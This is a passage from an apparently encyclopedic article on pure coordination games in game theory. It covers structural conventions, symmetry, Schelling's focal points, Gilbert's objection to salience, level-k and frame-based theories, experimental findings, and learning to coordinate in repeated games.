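Ann          Ben

A1 --------- B1

A2 --------- B2
    \     /
       X
    /     \
A3 --------- B3
```

If Ben chose at random, Ann would win with probability 1/3 if she chose A1 and 2/3 if she chose A2 or A3. Ben's calculation is the same. Players who maximise their chance of a match in this way both choose from the block, where every combination wins.

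They could also look for the simplest way to coordinate. The pair A1 with B1 is the only winning combination without an equivalent, so players who look for simplicity choose it and also win. Goranko and colleagues call this the Occam razor principle. But if Ann maximises her chances by choosing from the block while Ben looks for simplicity and chooses B1, they are certain to lose. If each player is equally likely to follow either principle, they win half the time. They would do slightly better by choosing among all three options at random, since five of the nine combinations win.

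Nobody can follow both principles in this game, so the principles cannot both be purely rational. Goranko and colleagues suggest that perhaps neither is. The argument for the block assumes that the partner chooses at random, which is hard to justify if it is common belief that both players are rational. Oddly, they point out, players who know nothing about each other's rationality may have good reason to choose from the block, and so win, but they would lose this reason if they believed each other to be rational.

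The argument from probability, which favours the option most likely to win against a random partner, can go badly wrong. In the game above where each player has one option with two lines, that option has a 2/3 chance of winning against a random partner, but if both players choose it, they are certain to lose. In a game with an isolated pair and two separate blocks of the same kind, an option in a block wins against two of the partner's five options, while the isolated option wins against only one. Yet two players who both choose from the blocks will pick the same block only half the time, whereas choosing the isolated pair would have guaranteed a win. Goranko and colleagues would therefore maximise probability only where their other principles give no answer.

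Goranko and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to say where pure rationality ends. In a sense, a strongest purely rational principle must exist, since one could combine all the principles that ideally rational agents follow. But writing it down would require already knowing how such agents reason. The strongest candidate in the paper combines iterated elimination with the avoidance of bad symmetries. The paper leaves open whether this candidate can be strengthened, and even whether it might conflict with some principle that nobody has thought of yet.

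### Games that no structural convention can solve

If the players could talk before they knew which game they would face, they could agree on any structural rule, however arbitrary, without settling what is purely rational. Goranko and colleagues call such a rule a structural convention. For the game with a pair and a block, either "prefer the pair" or "prefer the block" would work.

They can state exactly which games would still defeat the players. They call a game structurally indeterminate if every winning combination has a bad symmetry, and prove two theorems:

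1. No structural rule can solve a structurally indeterminate game.
2. There is a single structural rule that solves every win-lose coordination game that is not structurally indeterminate.

The proof that such games cannot be solved generalises the argument about the trains. To solve a game, a rule must permit at least one winning combination of options. It must then also permit every option that is structurally equivalent to one in that combination. If the game is structurally indeterminate, some combination of these permitted options loses.

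Goranko and colleagues prove the other theorem by constructing a rule. The player considers every way of writing the game as a string of zeros and ones and picks the string that represents the smallest number. She finds the first winning combination without a bad symmetry in that version of the game. She then translates the combination back into the game in front of her and allows herself every option that could correspond to her part in it. Two players who have agreed on this procedure will always win if the game is not structurally indeterminate, but they are unlikely to both come up with it independently.

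A small change can make a structurally indeterminate game determinate. Take the game in which each player has one option with two lines, and add two blocks in which each player has three options and every combination within a block wins. The blocks are interchangeable, so the game is structurally indeterminate. If one block instead has four options for each player, the players can tell the blocks apart. A convention to prefer either the larger or the smaller block would then work, but someone still has to choose between these two conventions.

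The train game is the simplest interesting game that no structural convention can solve. Nor can one solve the restaurant game with two or more equally good restaurants. But a player who cannot guarantee a win should still try to improve her chances. With two open restaurants and a closed one, no structural rule guarantees a meeting, but going to the closed one would still be foolish. Goranko and colleagues leave open how players should maximise their chances in such games.

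### Relabelling in games with other payoffs

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already imposed a similar requirement in their theory of equilibrium selection, which covers games with any payoffs. If someone renames the players and options, the solution must stay the same except for the corresponding changes of name. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, trace the underlying notion of symmetry to the mathematician John Nash, who proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all its symmetries.

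A theory can therefore always select a solution that stays the same when the game is relabelled, but that solution may be a poor one. In the train game, the only equilibrium that respects all the symmetries is for both players to toss a coin. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics describe four people around a table who must all choose the same one of four identical objects. If they all choose at random, as the symmetry requires, they succeed with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64.

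Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics imagine that each player consults a different game theorist, and that each theorist writes the game down in their own way. A recommendation must be a Nash equilibrium, give interchangeable options the same probability, and give interchangeable players the same advice.

Under these conditions, players can do better by choosing an option that pays less. Suppose two players choose among four objects. Three of these pay each player $12 if both choose the same one, and the fourth pays each player x dollars if both choose it. Since nothing distinguishes the three $12 objects, players who aim for them match only a third of the time and expect $4 each. The fourth object has a different payoff, so both players can identify it and be sure of matching on it. It is therefore the better recommendation whenever x is more than 4. For example, if x is 5, both players should choose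 the $5 object even though the other three pay $12.

Harsanyi and Selten also allowed a renaming to rescale a player's payoffs. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics reject this for their purposes, because it could make players count as interchangeable when their payoffs clearly distinguish them. The difference can decide whether players coordinate. In the game where each player has one option with two lines, suppose a win pays Ann £1 and Ben £2. The players could always win by following the rule "whoever gains more takes the option with two lines". But if payoffs count only up to a change of scale, they can't use this rule, because it depends on comparing the sizes of their gains.

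### Determining the symmetries of players and options together

It is not always easy to see which options are interchangeable. In the following game from Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, both players receive the payoff shown:

| | Ben: Left | Ben: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Top** | 6 | 7 |
| **Ann: Middle** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ann: Bottom** | 0 | 10 |

Middle and Bottom are not interchangeable, even though swapping Left and Right turns one row into the other. Left and Right give different payoffs against Top, so Bottom can be identified as the row with a payoff of 10 in the column containing the 7. Treating Middle and Bottom as interchangeable would lead to a contradiction, because the game has no equilibrium in which Ann plays them with the same probability.

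Players can be interchangeable even if none of their options are. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. Swapping the players leaves the game unchanged only if the restaurants are swapped too. Advising each player to go to their own favourite treats them alike but guarantees that they miss each other. The only equilibrium that treats them alike is the one in which both randomise.

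An exchange of players counts as a symmetry of a game if some renaming of their options, combined with the exchange, leaves the game unchanged. Requiring every joint renaming of players and options to leave the game unchanged would be too strict. As *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* points out, only games in which everyone always gets the same constant payoff would then qualify as symmetric.

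Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics use a three-player example to show that we can't first work out which options are interchangeable and then which players are. In their game, which is not a coordination game, Ann and Ben each call heads or tails. Carol chooses whether Ann wins if the calls match and Ben wins if they differ, or the reverse. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 0. Carol gets 1 if the calls match and 0 if they differ, whichever rule she chose.

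Carol's two options differ only in which role they give to Ann and which to Ben, so if Ann and Ben are interchangeable, her options are too. But exchanging Ann and Ben leaves the game unchanged only if one also exchanges Carol's options, as the full renamings of Goranko and colleagues do. Anyone who compares the options while keeping the players fixed will miss this symmetry and conclude that Carol's options are not interchangeable, and therefore that Ann and Ben are not either.

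Even with the players kept fixed, comparing options two at a time can miss a solution. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics construct a game with six options for each player, which seem to fall into groups of three when compared in pairs. The best recommendation that respects these groups is to choose at random within one of them, for an expected payoff of 1 to each player. But if the players connect the options that pay off together, four of the twelve form a short loop and the other eight form a long one. Two options in the short loop guarantee each player 4, and the players can identify them from the payoffs alone.

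Labels can break symmetries that payoffs leave intact. If one of four otherwise identical objects has a different shape, players can recognise it even if they have never seen either shape before. This adds to the equilibria that the consultants may recommend rather than narrowing them down, because the consultants may now treat the odd object differently from the rest. To choose among them, Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics assume that the players share a further norm, such as preferring the recommendation that is best for everyone. Under that norm the players pick the odd object, but the norm does not help if two of the objects have one shape and two have the other. Unless the players also share a ranking of the shapes, the consultants can only advise them to choose among all four at random.

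## Focal points and whether salience gives a reason to act

People choosing between equally good options usually know more than the payoffs, such as what the options are called, where they are and how others tend to use them. Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can use such details to coordinate. He asked a group of students to imagine that they had to meet a stranger in New York City, with no agreed time or place and no way of getting in touch. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal.

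A library or a bar would have served just as well as Grand Central, and the students had no reason to think otherwise. If two people chose at random among only a hundred places and the 24 hours of the day, they would meet once in 2,400 attempts on average. But people traditionally met at Grand Central, and each student could expect a stranger to know this. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Players choose it because it stands out and each expects it to stand out to the others.

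In another of his questions, two players each write down a claim to part of $100. They get what they claimed if the claims add up to $100 or less, and nothing otherwise. Any two claims that add up to exactly $100 form an equilibrium, so there are 101 such pairs even if claims are limited to whole dollars. Each player would like the larger share, so this is not a pure coordination game, yet 36 of 40 people claimed $50.

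Schelling compared finding a focal point to finding the key to a puzzle, and did not expect a general theory to list focal points in advance. A couple who have lost each other in a department store might both go to the lost-property office as a joke, or each might ask where they would have agreed to meet if they had planned ahead. In Sugden's reading, each player reasons roughly that the players need a clue pointing to one option, that most problems contain such a clue, and that a player who finds one should follow it if nothing else looks as much like a clue.

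A clue can help players coordinate even if it isn't a good reason for anything else. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 5 for meeting at either station, so the two equilibria are equally good. A player who waits alone gets 1 at St Pancras but nothing at Marylebone. Schelling discussed a game with this structure, in which the players treat the small difference as a pointer towards the equilibrium that corresponds to meeting at St Pancras. They do so because they need "an excuse, if not a reason" for preferring one equilibrium and can find no other.

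Schelling insisted that this way of choosing is rational, and Sugden traces his case to three practical claims: following the clue is good advice for one person, given how others already behave; it becomes better advice as more people follow it; and everyone does better if all follow it than if nobody does. Schelling thought that people should do at least as well with a theory of correct play as without it, and they do worse with one whose only advice is to toss a coin.

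### Measuring how often people match

Schelling called his own sample unscientific. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) put similar questions to people under controlled conditions, paid them for matching answers, and confirmed his informal findings. In *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games*, Mehta (1994) reported a companion experiment that tested whether players find focal points by drawing on shared ideas of what stands out. The equilibria in its games differed only in their labels.

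A high rate of matching does not show how people achieved it, since they might all like the same thing. Mehta and her co-authors therefore developed a way to separate what people like from what they expect others to pick. Participants first pick any option they wish, and nothing depends on what others pick. They then earn money by guessing what another participant picked. An option has primary salience if many people are inclined to pick it anyway. It has secondary salience if people choose it because they expect others to pick it. Later experimenters compared both tasks with a third, in which participants earn money by choosing the same option as a partner.

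To compare the tasks, researchers use a coordination index, which is the chance that two participants drawn at random chose alike. If n people took part and m₁ of them chose option 1, m₂ chose option 2 and so on up to option k, the index is

[m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + … + mₖ(mₖ − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

The denominator counts the ways of drawing one participant and then another. The numerator counts those in which both chose the same option. Subtracting 1 prevents anyone from being paired with themselves.

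The formula can be applied to an experiment by Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*. Students at the University of California, San Diego, chose one of three names: James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, two little-known American presidents, and the Chinese city of Tianjin. Each earned $5 for choosing the same name as an anonymous partner. The names were on cards that the students shuffled first, so they could not coordinate on the top of a list. Of the 75 students who played, 64% chose Tianjin, 21% Buchanan and 15% Pierce, which corresponds to 48, 16 and 11 people. The index is therefore

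(48 × 47 + 16 × 15 + 11 × 10) / (75 × 74) = 2,606 / 5,550 ≈ 0.47.

Random choice among three options would give an index of 0.33. Some researchers divide the index by this chance level, so that 1 means no better than random. Here the result is 1.41.

### Gilbert's objection

Most of these students noticed that Tianjin was the odd one out and chose it. Gilbert concluded in *Rationality and Salience* (1989) that noticing the odd one out gives a rational agent no reason to choose it.

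In her example, a kidnapper has locked two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has a board with a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button. The kidnapper will free them if they press the same colour at a quarter past twelve and kill them otherwise. To pass the time, he plays them the radio. An announcer describes the President's birthday party, where the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets, the First Lady's dress and all the food will be red. When Sally and Joe look at their boards, red stands out to both, and each knows that it stands out to the other.

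Sally should press red if Joe will. To find out whether he will, she tries to reconstruct his reasoning. He should press red if she will, so he tries to reconstruct hers. Neither finds anything in the other's reasoning that favours pressing red. They have common knowledge that red stands out, but each still needs a reason to expect the other to press it. This is the same regress that kept Ann and Ben from choosing a station.

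Appealing to probabilities does not solve the problem. Sally should press red if she thinks Joe is more likely to press it than any other colour, but Gilbert asks what justifies that belief. If Sally knew from experience that people usually choose what stands out, she could expect Joe to press red. Gilbert excludes such knowledge because she wants to know whether reason alone could produce the human habit of choosing conspicuous options.

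Gilbert supports her argument with two changes to the radio broadcast. In one, the announcer adds that, according to Sally's husband, she avoids whatever stands out. Joe then has reason to avoid red, and so does Sally, since she knows what he has heard. One could still say that red's prominence gives them some reason to press it, but that the news about Sally outweighs it. This is harder to say of the other change, in which the announcer reports only that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will do anything to avoid it. Red now stands out more than any other colour because neither of them will press it. Gilbert finds it hard to believe that this prominence gives them even a weak reason to press it.

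The philosopher Jane Heal had argued that the players do have a reason to choose red. They can coordinate only if one colour is singled out, and red is the only one that is, so choosing it is the easiest and most reliable way to coordinate. Gilbert replies that they would coordinate just as well if both pressed blue. Red is more reliable only if people tend to choose what stands out, and Heal had said that the players need not appeal to any such tendency. Gilbert also suspects that "singling out" is ambiguous. Red is singled out in the sense that both players notice it, but to solve their problem, each would have to see that red is the colour to press.

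She makes a similar reply to Gauthier's proposal that players redescribe the game in terms of prominence. Ann has reason to redescribe it only if she expects Ben to do so, and Ben is in the same position, so choosing a description raises the same problem as choosing a station.

Gilbert accepts that people coordinate on whatever stands out. She suggests that they may simply feel pulled towards it, perhaps because evolution favoured creatures who shared this pull. Someone who knows that others feel it too has good reason to go along with it. Over time, people may come to believe that rationality requires the obvious choice. Gilbert compares this to David Hume's account of causation, in which the mind projects its own habit of expectation onto the world.

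Schelling and Gilbert disagree less than they seem to. His advice is good "given how others already behave", and she grants that knowing this would give Sally a reason to act. They differ over whether rationality includes such knowledge. For Schelling, a rational player uses any information that helps. Gilbert asks about players who know only the payoffs, that both are rational, and that one option stands out. These players are no better off than Ann and Ben, who had no option that stood out. So someone relying on a focal point needs evidence about the partner as well as the options.

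### Replying to someone who just picks

Level-k theories would end the regress by having each player expect a partner one level below and choose the best reply. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theories, players reply to a mixture of all the levels below their own.

In level-k accounts of focal points, level-0 players follow their inclinations without considering what others will do, instead of choosing at random. Suppose Ann and Ben must mark the same block out of ten, of which one is red and nine are blue, and that 19% of level-0 players choose the red block and 9% choose each blue one. Two level-0 players then match only about 11% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from random choice. A level-1 player who knows these percentages always marks the red block, because it gives her a 19% chance of matching a level-0 player, compared with 9% for any blue block. A level-2 player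 expects to meet a level-1 player, so she also marks the red block. Two players at these higher levels are therefore certain to match.

A slight shared inclination can therefore lead to complete agreement. The regress of expectations stops at a person who acts on the inclination without asking what anyone expects. If Sally thinks that Joe may press red merely because he has just heard about it, she has a reason to press red too, which Gilbert could not find in salience alone.

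Lewis suggested that each player might expect the others to choose the option that stands out as a last resort, when they have no better reason for choosing. Each player then has a good reason to choose it too, even if nobody actually has this tendency. Gilbert finds it disturbing that everyone in this account acts for a reason while wrongly believing that everyone else acts on impulse. She thinks it more plausible that people usually start with their own inclination to choose the option and then see no reason to resist it.

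The account also requires that people who just pick favor some option. If they are equally likely to mark any of the ten blocks, each block gives a level-1 player a 10% chance of matching, so the player has no reason to prefer one. Researchers also can't work out from the account which option people will favor and have to find out by asking people to pick.

### How a description turns a tie into a Hi-Lo game

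Another group of theories starts from how players describe their options to themselves. Michael Bacharach developed variable frame theory, in which a player can choose an option only under a description that occurs to her. Sugden, Maarten Janssen and André Casajus developed related accounts. Sugden credits Gauthier with an early version of the central insight, that a pure tie under one description can be a Hi-Lo game under another.

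Bacharach's example, which Sugden retells, has one circle and nine triangles. It works in the same way with the ten blocks. Ann can tell the red block from the blue ones, but she has no way to describe any particular blue block. So she does not really have ten options. She can mark any block at random, mark a blue block at random, or mark the red block. If Ben sees the blocks as she does, their chances of marking the same one are:

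| | Ben: any block | Ben: a blue block | Ben: the red block |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: any block** | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| **Ann: a blue block** | 1/10 | 1/9 | 0 |
| **Ann: the red block** | 1/10 | 0 | 1 |

If both players mark a block at random, they match one time in ten. If both mark a blue block at random, they match one time in nine. If both mark the red block, they always match. When the players choose among these three methods instead of among ten tied blocks, marking the red block is clearly best for both players.

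In this account, the red block has an advantage because the description "the red block" fits only one block, whereas "a blue block" fits nine. No one needs to feel drawn to red. If nine blocks were red and one blue, the same reasoning would lead to the blue block.

The table does not fully answer Gilbert's objection, however. If Ann expects Ben to mark a blue block, her best reply is to mark a blue block too, since a chance of 1/9 is better than none. Players who reason individually therefore still need a reason to expect each other to choose red. Players who reason as a team do not need one, because they look for the best combination of choices, and there is now only one. The theory thus turns the problem of salience into the problem of Hi-Lo, and solves it to the extent that team reasoning or a similar principle solves Hi-Lo. This is still progress, because almost everyone finds choosing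 High easier to justify than choosing a conspicuous colour.

Gauthier's players decide how to conceive of their situation, which exposes his account to Gilbert's objection. Bacharach's account has the advantage of taking the descriptions available to each player as given. Ann, for example, sees the blocks as red and blue without deciding to.

The result depends heavily on which descriptions come to mind. Suppose the blocks stand in a row and both players think of them as "first from the left", "second from the left" and so on. Each description now fits exactly one block, so the players again have ten equally good ways of matching with certainty. To use the colours, they must ignore the positions or give them less weight. If there were only one red and one blue block, the colours would not help, because neither is rarer than the other.

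Players may also notice different things. Suppose two of the ten blocks are red and Ann sees a faint knot in one of the blue ones. If she and Ben both mark a red block, they match half the time. If players who notice the knot mark that block and the others mark a red one, Ann matches Ben only if he has noticed it too. The knot is a better guide than the colour only if she thinks he is more than 50% likely to have seen it.

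### What the experiments decide between them

The two approaches often lead to the same choice. The red block attracts the eye, and it is also the only one of its colour. To tell the approaches apart, experimenters need options where the odd one out is not the one people would pick or expect others to pick.

Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran such a test in Amsterdam and Nottingham, published in 2010 as *Explaining Focal Points*. They compared three instructions: pick an option, guess what someone else picked, or try to choose the same option as a partner. Some of their sets combined a less prominent town with several capitals. Gneezy and Rottenstreich report that Dutch participants were given Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17% guessed that another person had picked Mannheim, less than the 20% expected from random guessing, but 44% chose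 it when they were trying to coordinate.

Level-k reasoning cannot easily explain that jump. If few people expect others to pick Mannheim, a player who responds to those others should pick another town, and so should a player who responds to her. But Mannheim is the only town in the set that is not a capital, so players looking for a rule that both could follow had good reason to choose it.

In England, participants faced a choice between Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Calais was the odd one out, but 51% guessed that others had picked Paris, and 61% chose Paris when trying to coordinate. Level-k reasoning predicts this result. The participants seem to have asked which city others would think of first and then chosen it themselves.

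Both methods worked better than chance. Even if the remaining choices had been spread evenly over the other four options, two Dutch participants would have matched about 27% of the time and two English participants about 41%, compared with 20% for random choice. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that most people in each place used a common way of finding focal points, and that this reflected an ability to solve coordination problems that neither theory captures by itself. The Dutch and English examples used different sets of towns, so they do not show that the participants' nationality caused the difference.

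Gneezy and Rottenstreich suspected that 44% might be low, and that more people would have chosen Mannheim if the other towns had also been obscure. Their experiment varied how well known the options were but always included two presidents and one Chinese city. They also added a task in which one participant first named the odd one out, and later participants each earned $5 if they and their partner both chose that option.

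The table shows how many participants chose the Chinese city in each task:

| Options | Pick | Guess | Coordinate | Find the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin** | 48% | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| **Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai** | 40% | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| **Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin** | 27% | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| **Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai** | 71% | 76% | 74% | 94% |

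The most revealing case is the choice between Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin. When asked to pick the odd one out, 80% chose Tianjin, so most participants could see that it was different. When asked to coordinate, only 22% chose it, while 40% chose Washington and 37% chose Lincoln. Two participants in the coordination task would have matched about 34% of the time, almost the same rate as if they had chosen at random. They would have matched about 65% of the time if they had chosen as participants did in the odd-one-out task.

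Gneezy and Rottenstreich infer that people use team reasoning to find the odd one out when all the options are obscure, but consider what others might find salient when some are famous. Their evidence is weaker for the set with Buchanan, Pierce and Tianjin, because Tianjin was also the most popular choice among people who were just picking. Anyone trying to match those people would choose Tianjin too, so the rise from 46% to 64% could reflect further steps of level-k reasoning.

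Neither theory easily explains the results for the set with Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai. Shanghai was the odd one out, the most popular pick and the most popular guess, so either kind of reasoning should have led players to it. Yet only 38% chose it when trying to coordinate. Perhaps some players thought first of Shanghai's fame and then noticed that the two presidents were just as famous, or tried to use one clue while their partners used another. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether either explanation is right.

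Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) studied the same question in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, using payoffs instead of famous names. Each of their games had three equilibria in which neither player chose at random. Two were interchangeable, and the third was always the best for players who reasoned as a team. Level-k theory predicted the third equilibrium in some games but not in others.

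Team reasoning and level-k theory can lead to different choices. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 10 for matching on either of two interchangeable options and 9 for matching on a third. A team should take the third option because it is the only one on which they can be sure to match, just as players facing three identical $12 objects and one $5 object should choose the $5 one. Level-1 players, who assume their partner picks at random among all three options, avoid the third because they expect only 3 from it and 10/3 from each of the others.

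Faillo and colleagues found that people were more likely to reason in terms of what was best for the pair if the best equilibrium also gave the players more equal payoffs than the others. They were less likely to if both players would get more from the other equilibria, as in this example. People seem able to reason in both ways, and features of the game affect which way they use, so the experiments do not show that one theory is right and the other wrong. This leaves players with a further problem of coordinating on how to reason, since they can fail to match if one looks for the odd option and the other for the famous one.

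### When the payoffs differ slightly

In all the experiments with towns and presidents, the participants had no stake in which option they matched on. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested what happens when players have such a stake. Labels were effective when every way of matching paid both players the same. When each way of matching paid one player more than the other, even a tiny difference in pay could lead to many failures to coordinate despite the labels.

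It may seem odd that a few cents should matter when both players still lose far more by failing to match. Level-k reasoning suggests one way it could happen. Suppose St Pancras stands out, but meeting there pays Ann 5 and Ben 5.1, while meeting at Marylebone pays Ann 5.1 and Ben 5. Suppose also that someone who just picks goes for the station where they would earn more. The choices at each level are then:

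| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | Marylebone | St Pancras |
| **Level 1** | St Pancras | Marylebone |
| **Level 2** | Marylebone | St Pancras |

At level 1, Ann goes to St Pancras because she expects Ben to follow his own interest there, and Ben goes to Marylebone because he expects her to follow hers, so they miss each other. At level 2, each expects the other to accommodate them, so each goes to the station they prefer, and they miss again. Two players at the same level always go to different stations, even though the 0.1 difference in payoff would hardly matter to them if they met. The station names no longer guide anyone, because players expect others to act on the payoffs instead.

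Some coordination is still possible. If people who just pick are still drawn to St Pancras because it stands out, players at higher levels will go there as before. Ann and Ben could also agree, as a team, that 0.1 is not worth missing each other for and that the prominent station is the obvious place, but each would have to expect the other to do the same.

This limits what one can conclude from Schelling's question about dividing $100. The players' interests conflicted more sharply there, yet most people claimed $50. That number was prominent, but it was also the only claim that gave both players the same amount while using all the money, so the payoffs distinguished it. In the train example with unequal payoffs, neither station offers an equal split, so the players can rely only on the names.

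### What the players have to share

Both theories work only if the players share something that does not follow from their rationality. In level-k accounts, Ann needs a roughly correct idea of what Ben, or someone he is thinking about, would be inclined to pick. She can usually get this by consulting her own inclinations, if his are similar. In variable frame theory, the players need to divide up the options in the same way and have grounds for thinking that they do.

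Suppose Ann and Ben must each mark one of ten blocks, and they succeed only if they mark the same one. Only one block is red, but Ben is colour-blind, and the blocks look alike to him except that one of the blue ones is larger than the rest. Ann has not noticed the size. She reasons that Ben will also see that only one block is red, and that they are sure to match if both mark it. Ben reasons in the same way about the large block. They therefore mark different blocks, even though each has correctly worked out what would be best for two people who both see what he or she sees.

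Some of what people share comes from having similar eyes and minds. A red block among nine blue ones would stand out to most people with normal colour vision, whatever language they spoke, because it differs from the rest. But much of what people share is local knowledge. The students in San Diego could recognise Lincoln as a famous president and Pierce as an obscure one. Someone who had never studied American history would see two unfamiliar names, and might not know that Tianjin was a city.

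In her example, Gilbert says only that the red button would presumably stand out to a population of Western academics. One reason she gives for separating salience from rationality is that we might meet rational beings without human psychologies. Such a being could understand the kidnapper's instructions perfectly and hear the same broadcast, yet have no idea why its mentions of tablecloths and strawberries should make anyone press red.

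## Precedent and learning in repeated games

So far Ann and Ben have had only one chance to meet. If Ann came to London every week, and each learned afterwards where the other had gone, they might settle on a station after a few attempts. Gilbert's argument about precedent gives a reason to doubt this, but it concerns a single earlier meeting. With many rounds, players can also plan how their later choices will depend on earlier results.

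In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) worked out how two players with identical preferences should play a repeated coordination game if they do not know how their partner will choose between equally good options. The players share no names for their options, but they remember every round and want the highest total payoff, usually with less weight on later rounds.

A strategy in a repeated game specifies what to do after every possible history of play, and may include random choices. Haller and Crawford allow only "attainable" strategies, which require a player to treat options alike until something distinguishes them, and require two players to follow the same strategy if nothing distinguishes their positions. These requirements are close to the structural rules of Goranko and colleagues, except that a strategy can assign probabilities and the history of play counts as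 part of the structure.

With k interchangeable options, an attainable strategy has Ann choose each with probability 1/k in the first round. Afterwards, she and Ben can describe some options in ways they both understand, such as "the one we both chose" or "the one neither of us chose". These descriptions pick out the same option for both players even if they privately number the options differently.

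### Two, three and four options

Two people who keep stepping into each other's way on a narrow pavement are playing a repeated game with two options. They can pass if both step to their own left or both to their own right. Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2020) use this example in *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games*, a study of how quickly players can first make matching choices.

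With two options, a failure teaches the players nothing. Ann has chosen one option and Ben the other, and exchanging both the players and the options leaves this history unchanged. They will match in the next round only if exactly one of them switches. If each switches with probability s, the chance of this is 2s(1 − s), which is never more than one half. The best they can do is to toss a coin in every round until they match, which takes on average

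½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2 rounds.

They may be unlucky for much longer, since no number of rounds guarantees a match.

Coordinating is easier with three options than with two. Imagine a version of rock, paper, scissors in which both players win if they make the same sign. Players who choose at random match in the first round with probability 1/3. If instead Ann shows rock and Ben shows paper, scissors is the only sign neither has used, so they can both show it in the second round. They need ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2 = 1⅔ rounds on average, and never more than two.

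With four options, a first-round mismatch leaves two that the players have tried and two that they have not. If both now choose at random between the tried options, they match half the time. Another mismatch leaves their chances unchanged, so they need two more rounds on average after the first. The same is true if both choose between the untried options. Either way, the whole game takes ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2½ rounds on average.

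The players could also mix these two methods. If one picks a tried option and the other an untried one, they miss, but only one option then remains untried and they can meet there next time. This exactly offsets the lower chance of an immediate match, so any mixture is as good as any other, provided both players use the same one. Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that there are infinitely many optimal rules for four options. If Ann's rule is to always pick a tried option and Ben's is to always pick an untried one, they are certain to miss in the second round.

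Their results for up to seven options are:

| Number of options | Shortest average time to a match | Rounds needed to guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No guarantee possible |
| 3 | 1⅔ | 2 |
| 4 | 2½ | No guarantee possible |
| 5 | 2⅓ | 3 |
| 6 | 2⅔ | No guarantee possible |
| 7 | 2 5/7 | 4 |

An odd number of options helps because each mismatch can use up two of them, until only one is left. With an even number, the players may use up all the options in pairs. With more options, the average rises towards three rounds but never reaches it, because after a first mismatch the players can always choose at random between the two options they have just tried, which gives them an even chance of matching in every later round.

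Players may even benefit from choosing an option that cannot win. Haller and Crawford give examples in which players sometimes do this early on, hoping to create a useful precedent. Suppose Ann and Ben have four options and may also sit out a round, which never counts as a match. If exactly one of them sits out the first round, the other's choice becomes the only option tried, and both can choose it in the second. If neither ever sits out, they miss 1.5 times on average before they match. If each sits out the first round with probability 1/4, the average falls to 1.375, even though they are less likely to match in that round.

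*Learning from Failure* (Blume and Franco, 2002) applies the same restriction on strategies to organisations whose members do not know in advance which combinations of actions succeed. They try combinations until one works or they run out of time.

### The tie between repeating and alternating

In Haller and Crawford's game, play continues after the first match. They write that the players can then maintain coordination "either by repeating those actions, or by alternating deterministically" between the two matching pairs. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, reply that these are two rules, and that the players cannot know which one to use.

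Suppose Ann and Ben have finally met at St Pancras. If both repeat their choices, they will meet there every week. If both alternate, they will meet at Marylebone next week, at St Pancras the week after, and so on. But if Ann repeats and Ben alternates, they will miss each other next week.

Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, shows that this is the original problem again, one level higher. Take a game with two options and two rounds, in which each match pays 1 to both players. In the first round they match half the time. In the second round, two players with the same rule are certain to match if they matched before and have an even chance if they did not, so they match with probability 3/4. Two players with different rules are certain to miss if they matched before, which reduces the probability to 1/4. The expected totals are:

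| | Ben repeats after a match | Ben alternates after a match |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann repeats after a match** | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| **Ann alternates after a match** | 0.75 | 1.25 |

(Bhaskar's own table has 1.5 where the rules agree, but the probabilities of 1/2 and 3/4 add up to 1.25.) The table has the same structure as the train game, with rules in place of stations. If each player picks a rule by tossing a coin, the expected total is 1, the same as if they ignored history and guessed in both rounds.

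Goyal and Janssen separate two assumptions about rationality. The first is that the players reason as a team about whole strategies. Goyal and Janssen find this reasonable when the players' interests coincide, but it ensures coordination only if one pair of strategies is uniquely best. The second is that the players will in fact follow the same optimal pair, which individuals who cannot communicate have no way to ensure. Goyal and Janssen think Haller and Crawford tacitly rely on this second assumption when they suppose that players carry out an optimal attainable plan.

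The objection fails when there are three options. After Ann and Ben match on one, the other two are still interchangeable, so the players cannot plan to move together to either of them. Repeating is the only rule that keeps them matched. Goyal and Janssen accept that players who reason as a team will therefore form a convention in this game, and in some games with five options. With two options, however, "the one we did not choose" is as precise a description as "the one we chose", so switching also keeps the players matched. With four options, or with six or more, more than one plan can again tie for best.

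Players might choose to repeat because repeating is simpler and most people would do it. Goyal and Janssen agree that one rule might be more prominent than another, but players who choose a rule for that reason are relying on a focal point again, this time among rules instead of stations.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm avoid the tie by ending the game at the first match. They prove that only one rule then has the shortest average time to a match, except when there are four options. They agree with Goyal and Janssen that players need a convention when several rules are equally good, but argue that rational players should adopt a rule if it is uniquely optimal.

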